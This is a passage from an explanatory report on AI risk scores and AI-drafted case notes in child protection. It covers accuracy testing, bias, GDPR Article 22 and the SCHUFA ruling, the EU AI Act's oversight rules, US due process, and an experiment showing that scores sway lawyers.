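Illingworth points out that these checks can miss an omission. If the software never retrieves a page about an earlier allegation, the summary can still be faithful to the passages it did retrieve, with every citation correct. The caseworker may then close a case that should have gone further. Illingworth concludes that AI should not be used for this work at all. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, since a tired person can also miss a page and the citations may help staff find important passages.

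### Checking a draft and overriding a score

When a caseworker corrects an AI draft, the final note may be the only version that anyone keeps. Any error the caseworker misses looks like the caseworker's own statement, so the agency cannot count how many errors caseworkers miss. By contrast, an agency can count how often supervisors in Allegheny override high scores, because in each case the software recommended one thing and the supervisor chose another.

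A draft also gives the worker more to check than a score does, because a score is a single claim about a family and a two-page note might contain fifty. If each claim has a 99 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that the whole note is right is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. About four notes in ten would then contain at least one error.

Those errors appear in the text, but a worker can notice an omission only by already knowing the missing fact or going back to the source. Allegheny's screeners could compare a faulty score with the phone call and the original records. A caseworker who saves time by reading a summary instead of the file does not have the information needed to check it. The manager and the judge are even less able to check it, since they were not at the visit and may see only the finished report.

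As a safeguard, the caseworker could write down the main concerns after a visit before opening the AI's draft, much as teams in Douglas County had to reach an initial view before they saw the score. The agency could also keep the draft alongside the final version, so that a reviewer could see what the worker changed. If the agency kept the recording too, the reviewer could check for omissions, but storing hours of private family conversation would create a privacy risk.

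### What a test of accuracy would have to measure

A useful test needs at least two figures:

support = statements backed by the source ÷ all statements in the summary

coverage = important facts in the summary ÷ important facts in the source

If a file contains 20 facts that matter to a child's safety, and the summary reports 12 of them correctly and adds nothing else, the summary has 100 percent support but 60 percent coverage. The DBS's automated checks mainly concern support. To measure coverage, experienced practitioners would have to read the file and list the important facts before seeing the summary.

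The practitioners would also have to judge whether the summary made the danger look greater or smaller than the source did, because the two figures together would not fully capture the mistake in Victoria, where the text mentioned the doll but reversed its meaning. They should do the same for notes that caseworkers wrote unaided from the same visits, since people also forget and soften things. An AI note with some omissions could still be better than one a caseworker typed from memory late in the evening.

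A test should also look for differences between groups. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. In child protection, researchers could give a model the same notes twice, once about a mother and once about a father, and compare how the summaries describe the danger.

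The test also has to include the caseworker's check of the draft, because agencies rely on this check. Researchers could plant errors and omissions in drafts and measure how many of them caseworkers find in the time they normally have. They could then randomly give managers either the checked AI note or the caseworker's own note from the same visit, and compare the managers' decisions. A difference would show that the wording had affected the decisions, even though nobody had seen a score.

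Illingworth found no published accuracy figure for the DBS tool, even though it is used on every referral that arrives through the portal. The Ada Lovelace Institute identified kinds of error through interviews, which cannot show how common those errors are. The department in Victoria searched its files for signs of ChatGPT use, but this did not measure how often the text was wrong.

Errors in case notes may also affect future risk scores. Japan plans to train a risk model on written case notes, and if AI summaries leave out a child's fear of a parent, the model cannot learn from it.

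## When the law treats a score as a decision

In a December 2023 case about credit, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a version of an argument that agencies make about risk scores. Agencies say that a person makes the decision and the score is only advice, much as a caseworker who signs an AI-drafted note takes responsibility for it.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

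Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but it kept the inputs and their weights secret and said that its clients made the lending decisions.

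The CJEU held that calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

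Such scores are still lawful if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Child protection agencies would mostly need such a law, because they do not act under a contract and a parent who fears losing a child can hardly consent freely. The safeguards must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which would include the behavioural health records in Allegheny's model. An explanatory recital to the regulation says that such a measure "should not concern a child".

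On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw consequences beyond credit scoring. DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI* reports the commissioner's point that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do the preparatory work for decisions.

### Applying the test to child protection

No court appears to have applied the SCHUFA test to a child protection score, and the GDPR does not bind the American agencies whose tools researchers have studied most. The table therefore shows what might happen if a European agency copied those tools.

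| Role of the output | American example | How much the outcome depends on it | Likely result under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory score | The Colorado trial | Teams investigated about the same share of families with and without it | Probably not an automated decision |
| Default with override | Allegheny's high-risk protocol | Staff investigated 82 percent of the children it covered | Arguable |
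| Automatic trigger | Michigan's Birth Match | An accurate match requires an investigation, unless one is already under way | Probably an automated decision, lawful only with a law and safeguards |

The default is the hardest case. Its investigation rate of 82 percent is high but falls short of "almost all cases". The rate also overstates how much staff relied on the score, since they would have investigated many of these families anyway. The default seems to have raised investigations by about 21 percentage points, so by that measure it changed the outcome for roughly one child in five.

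A court that looked only at how often staff agreed with the score could favour an agency whose staff exercised less judgement. Suppose one agency's supervisors read every file closely and agree with 95 percent of the high scores, while another's reject one in five almost at random to get through the queue. The second agency would seem to rely less on the score.

Who runs the model may matter too. The CJEU was worried that one organisation had the formula while another had the power to decide. A county that runs its own model can explain the score itself. A court might then ask only whether the county's final decision was "solely" automated, and a supervisor's genuine review would probably mean it was not. An agency that bought its scores from an outside company, as Illinois did, would be closer to the banks in the SCHUFA case.

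The effect on the family also has to be significant. An investigation probably qualifies, since it can lead to the child's removal or a listing on a state registry. It is less clear whether New York's score qualifies, because it only starts a second review inside the agency.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses but does not name child protection. This leaves open whether the category includes tools such as the model for finding vulnerable children that the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe had ready in 2018, or the AI tool for analysing referrals that Norrtälje in Sweden introduced in 2020. Examples from neighbouring fields in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest that the answer depends on who uses the score and for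 what.

A model is high-risk if the police use it to estimate whether someone will become the victim of a crime. The Commission's examples include domestic violence tools that draw on social services records. Its concerns about needless welfare checks, stigma and missed victims would apply equally to a child abuse score. But this category covers only law enforcement authorities and those acting on their behalf, so the same forecast about the same child could be high-risk when a police officer uses it and fall outside the category when a social worker does.

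Another category covers systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services. The Commission includes tools that rank people for scarce home care, but excludes tools that identify people in need of preventive care if the results don't affect who gets priority. Hello Baby's score determines which families get the most intensive help, so a European copy would probably be high-risk. A hotline score that leads to an investigation fits this category less easily, because people don't apply for investigations. The Act could therefore regulate a score used to offer help more strictly than one that leads to a compulsory visit.

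AI-written court reports raise a similar problem. Software that helps a judicial authority interpret facts is high-risk, and the Commission says social services may sometimes act on a court's behalf when the court appoints them to write a report. Software that drafted such a report could then be high-risk, but the same software might not be if the agency were a party to the case. Plain transcription of a court hearing falls outside this category, but the Commission says a tool that also picks out the key arguments might fall within it.

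According to the Commission, human involvement has "no effect on the classification" of a listed use, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding a person. Developers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, which includes predicting a family's behaviour from its records. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people wrote, so Birth Match and Michigan's points total might fall outside it, even though they leave workers less choice than most predictive models do.

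The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2025) had warned that unclear classification could create loopholes. The Commission's draft may not close them. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft has no formal timetable for adoption, and even the final version will not be binding.

The Act also bans some "social scoring". Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the ban covers scores based on people's behaviour or characteristics if the scores lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. AEQUITAS, a research project on fairness in AI, assessed a proposed hospital tool for spotting child neglect and concluded that the ban did not apply, because the tool would use medical data in a medical setting and further checks would be a proportionate response to suspected abuse. The first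 reason would not apply to a model that used jail and housing records to decide whom to investigate. Its developers would have to argue that those records are relevant to a child's safety and that an investigation is proportionate.

### What the Act requires of the person in charge

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the article's text, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly and to "disregard, override or reverse" it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the overseer must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, and that Article 26 requires the agency to choose competent, trained people with enough authority.

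Several of the American tools would have trouble meeting these rules if they applied. Michigan's caseworkers can raise a risk level but not lower it, so they could not reverse a high score. Allegheny's supervisors can reject any score, but many staff misunderstood what went into the scores, and some followed scores they disagreed with because they feared criticism.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but a July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, with a grace period for some existing systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also softened a general duty on training. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well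 enough. Agencies that use high-risk systems also gained a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias.

### Due process in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 22. Parents' main protection is the constitutional guarantee of due process, which grows stronger as the state's action becomes more serious. In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a state could not take an unmarried father's children without a hearing on whether he was a fit parent. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), it required at least "clear and convincing" evidence before a court can terminate parental rights. A high risk score could not meet that standard by itself, since it describes what happened to other families with similar records.

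For other decisions, courts often use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of an extra safeguard, and the burden on the government. A parent might argue that a chance to correct the records behind a score would prevent errors with little burden on the agency. The agency could reply that notifying parents before the first visit would give an abusive parent time to hide evidence. Both arguments are reasonable, and a right to see the records after the first visit would address both.

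But most of the tools operate before due process offers much protection. Courts have generally held that an investigation alone does not take away a parent's rights, so an agency can start one without a hearing. The law is strictest about removal and termination, but agencies use scores least in those decisions and most at the hotline, where few legal rules apply.

### Federal and state rules on government AI

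The main federal rules are in memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo defines "high-impact" AI to include systems whose output serves as the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, privacy and access to public programmes (ML Strategies, 2025). Agencies must test these systems before using them and have a plan to stop using them if they perform badly. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these minimum practices to a decade of advocacy that also shaped the Biden administration's memo, so the basic approach has survived a change of president.

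The memo covers what federal agencies do themselves, but states and counties run child protection, so a county that buys a tool to score hotline calls does not have to follow the memo. Federal civil rights law does apply to counties, which is why the Justice Department could look into Allegheny County's treatment of disabled parents.

State rules vary. Connecticut passed a law in 2023 that requires state agencies to list their AI systems and assess them for unlawful discrimination. Texas, which uses Birth Match, passed a law in 2025 that bans social scoring by government bodies, with wording similar to the EU's ban. Neither law gives parents a specific right to see a child protection score.

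### Whether a parent can see a score and contest it

European parents start from a better position. Where Article 22 applies, the agency must tell them that it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". They can request this information without going to court. In a 2025 case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that the explanation must be intelligible and a regulator or court must weigh any claim of trade secrecy. National law can restrict these rights to protect other people, for example by concealing who reported the family.

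American parents usually have to rely on a lawyer. Robin Frank, a child welfare attorney in Pittsburgh, said that courts and lawyers had been discouraged from asking about Allegheny's score. In *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, Matthew Trail (2024) argues that lawyers should ask anyway, because they have professional duties to understand relevant technology and to represent their clients diligently. They can use discovery, in which each side obtains relevant material from the other before a hearing. Trail sees no obvious legal ground for an agency to refuse, because a score that led to a case is evidence in that case.

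This argument is persuasive if the agency cites the score in court. If the score only prompted the first visit, the agency can reply that the judge must rule on what the caseworker found and that the reason for the visit is irrelevant. Discovery also doesn't help the many families whose cases never reach court. A parent whom the agency investigates and clears may never learn that there was a score.

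Even a parent who sees the score may struggle to dispute it, because nobody can prove that a 55 percent chance of removal was too high for one family. A parent can more easily dispute the records behind the score, for example by showing that an arrest record belongs to someone else. The right to see and correct those records would therefore help more parents than the right to see the score.

### How a score affected lawyers

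Allegheny keeps its score out of court partly so that it doesn't influence judges. Trail's experiment suggests this concern is justified. About 250 people with experience in child welfare or juvenile law completed its online survey between August 2022 and July 2023. Most were practising lawyers, 13 were law students, and only 10 were judges.

The participants read about two boys and answered as if they were the judge. Jonas, aged ten, might have suffered neglect and a lack of medical care, and Carlos, aged five, might have suffered neglect. Trail based both stories on real Texas cases in which the parties disagreed about whether to remove the child. On a six-point scale, they rated how likely they were to order that each boy go into state custody, go to a foster home, or live with his mother. The participants then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high risk score from a model described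 as 90 percent accurate, and answered the same questions again.

The table shows how far answers differed from those of participants who saw a low score. The figures appear to be points on the six-point scale, adjusted for each person's first answer.

| Order | Jonas, medium score | Jonas, high score | Carlos, medium score | Carlos, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State custody | +0.29 | +0.61 | +0.37 | +0.79 |
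| Foster home | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.72 | +0.35 | +0.78 |
| Home with the mother | −0.31 | −0.88 | −0.31 | −0.78 |

The high score moved opinion towards removal on every question. Participants' first answers were still the best predictor of their second ones, so most people adjusted their views rather than abandoning them. Their confidence barely changed.

Trail concludes that even a medium score makes lawyers more cautious about leaving a child at home. The experiment cannot establish this, because every participant saw a score and those who saw a medium score were compared with those who saw a low one. The low score may have reassured people while the medium score had no effect. Asking the same question again "given the new predictive risk modeling score" also invited participants to change their answers. As Trail acknowledges, none of the real models under discussion is 90 percent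 accurate. A judge who had heard witnesses and a lawyer's challenge to the model might also give the score less weight. The sample included only ten judges, so the experiment is mainly evidence about lawyers.

If a parent's lawyer obtains the score and puts it before the judge, a high score could hurt the parent more than keeping it secret would. One solution would be to give the lawyer the score and the underlying records, but keep the score from the judge unless the lawyer chooses to raise it.

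### A judgement or a signature

A law can require someone to approve a decision, but making that person think about it is much harder. In Victoria, a manager approved the court report that presented the doll as a strength of the family. The approval would have looked the same on file if the manager had never opened the report.

US federal recruitment guidance offers a useful test of whether a score supports professional judgement or replaces it. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* explains that human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-impact category. The test is whether the reviewer's independent evaluation supplies "the decision's own justification". A child protection agency could apply this by deleting the score from a supervisor's written reasons and checking whether the rest still supports the decision.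 Reasons that said only "Score of 19" would fail, while a note that a neighbour has twice found a toddler alone, and that no one has seen him since Monday, would pass.

Allegheny requires written reasons only for overriding the high-risk default. Requiring reasons for either choice would make agreeing with the score no easier than rejecting it, but it would add paperwork. Even then, people can write convincing reasons for a choice they have already made, as workers in Queensland did with their checklists. An agency would therefore still need to compare decisions made with and without the score.

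Aislinn Conrad, a social work scholar at the University of Iowa who used to investigate child abuse reports in Kansas, would give families more power. Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026) summarises a framework that Conrad published in October for agencies that deal with child abuse, partner violence and elder abuse. Under the framework, families and survivors should have a say in how an agency uses AI, understand why an algorithm flagged them, and be able to contest decisions. Agencies should audit a system for bias before using it and regularly afterwards, and should use AI to find people the housing, child care and other services they need rather than to increase surveillance.

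Conrad's first proposal would fill the largest gap in American practice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on staff to notice mistakes, but the parent is most likely to know that a record is wrong. New York does not tell families that its model flagged them, and Conrad's framework would require it to do so. The audit proposal is close to what federal agencies must already do for high-impact systems, but it would also cover the state and local agencies that run child protection.

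Conrad's third proposal, to identify communities where housing or services are inadequate, avoids judging individual parents but is harder to carry out. An agency with few places still has to choose among the families in those communities, and home visitors who bring help, as in Hello Baby, must also report suspected maltreatment. Conrad's warning that a model trained on biased data is "just biased automation" is too sweeping, given the evidence that Allegheny's tool did not widen racial gaps in screening and may have narrowed them.

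No agency has to follow the framework. Iowa could be an early test, since its health and human services department began working with Google in February 2026 on VISION, a child welfare information system that uses AI. Before caseworkers start to depend on the system, the state could decide what it will tell a parent whom the software flags and who will correct the record if the parent correctly disputes it.
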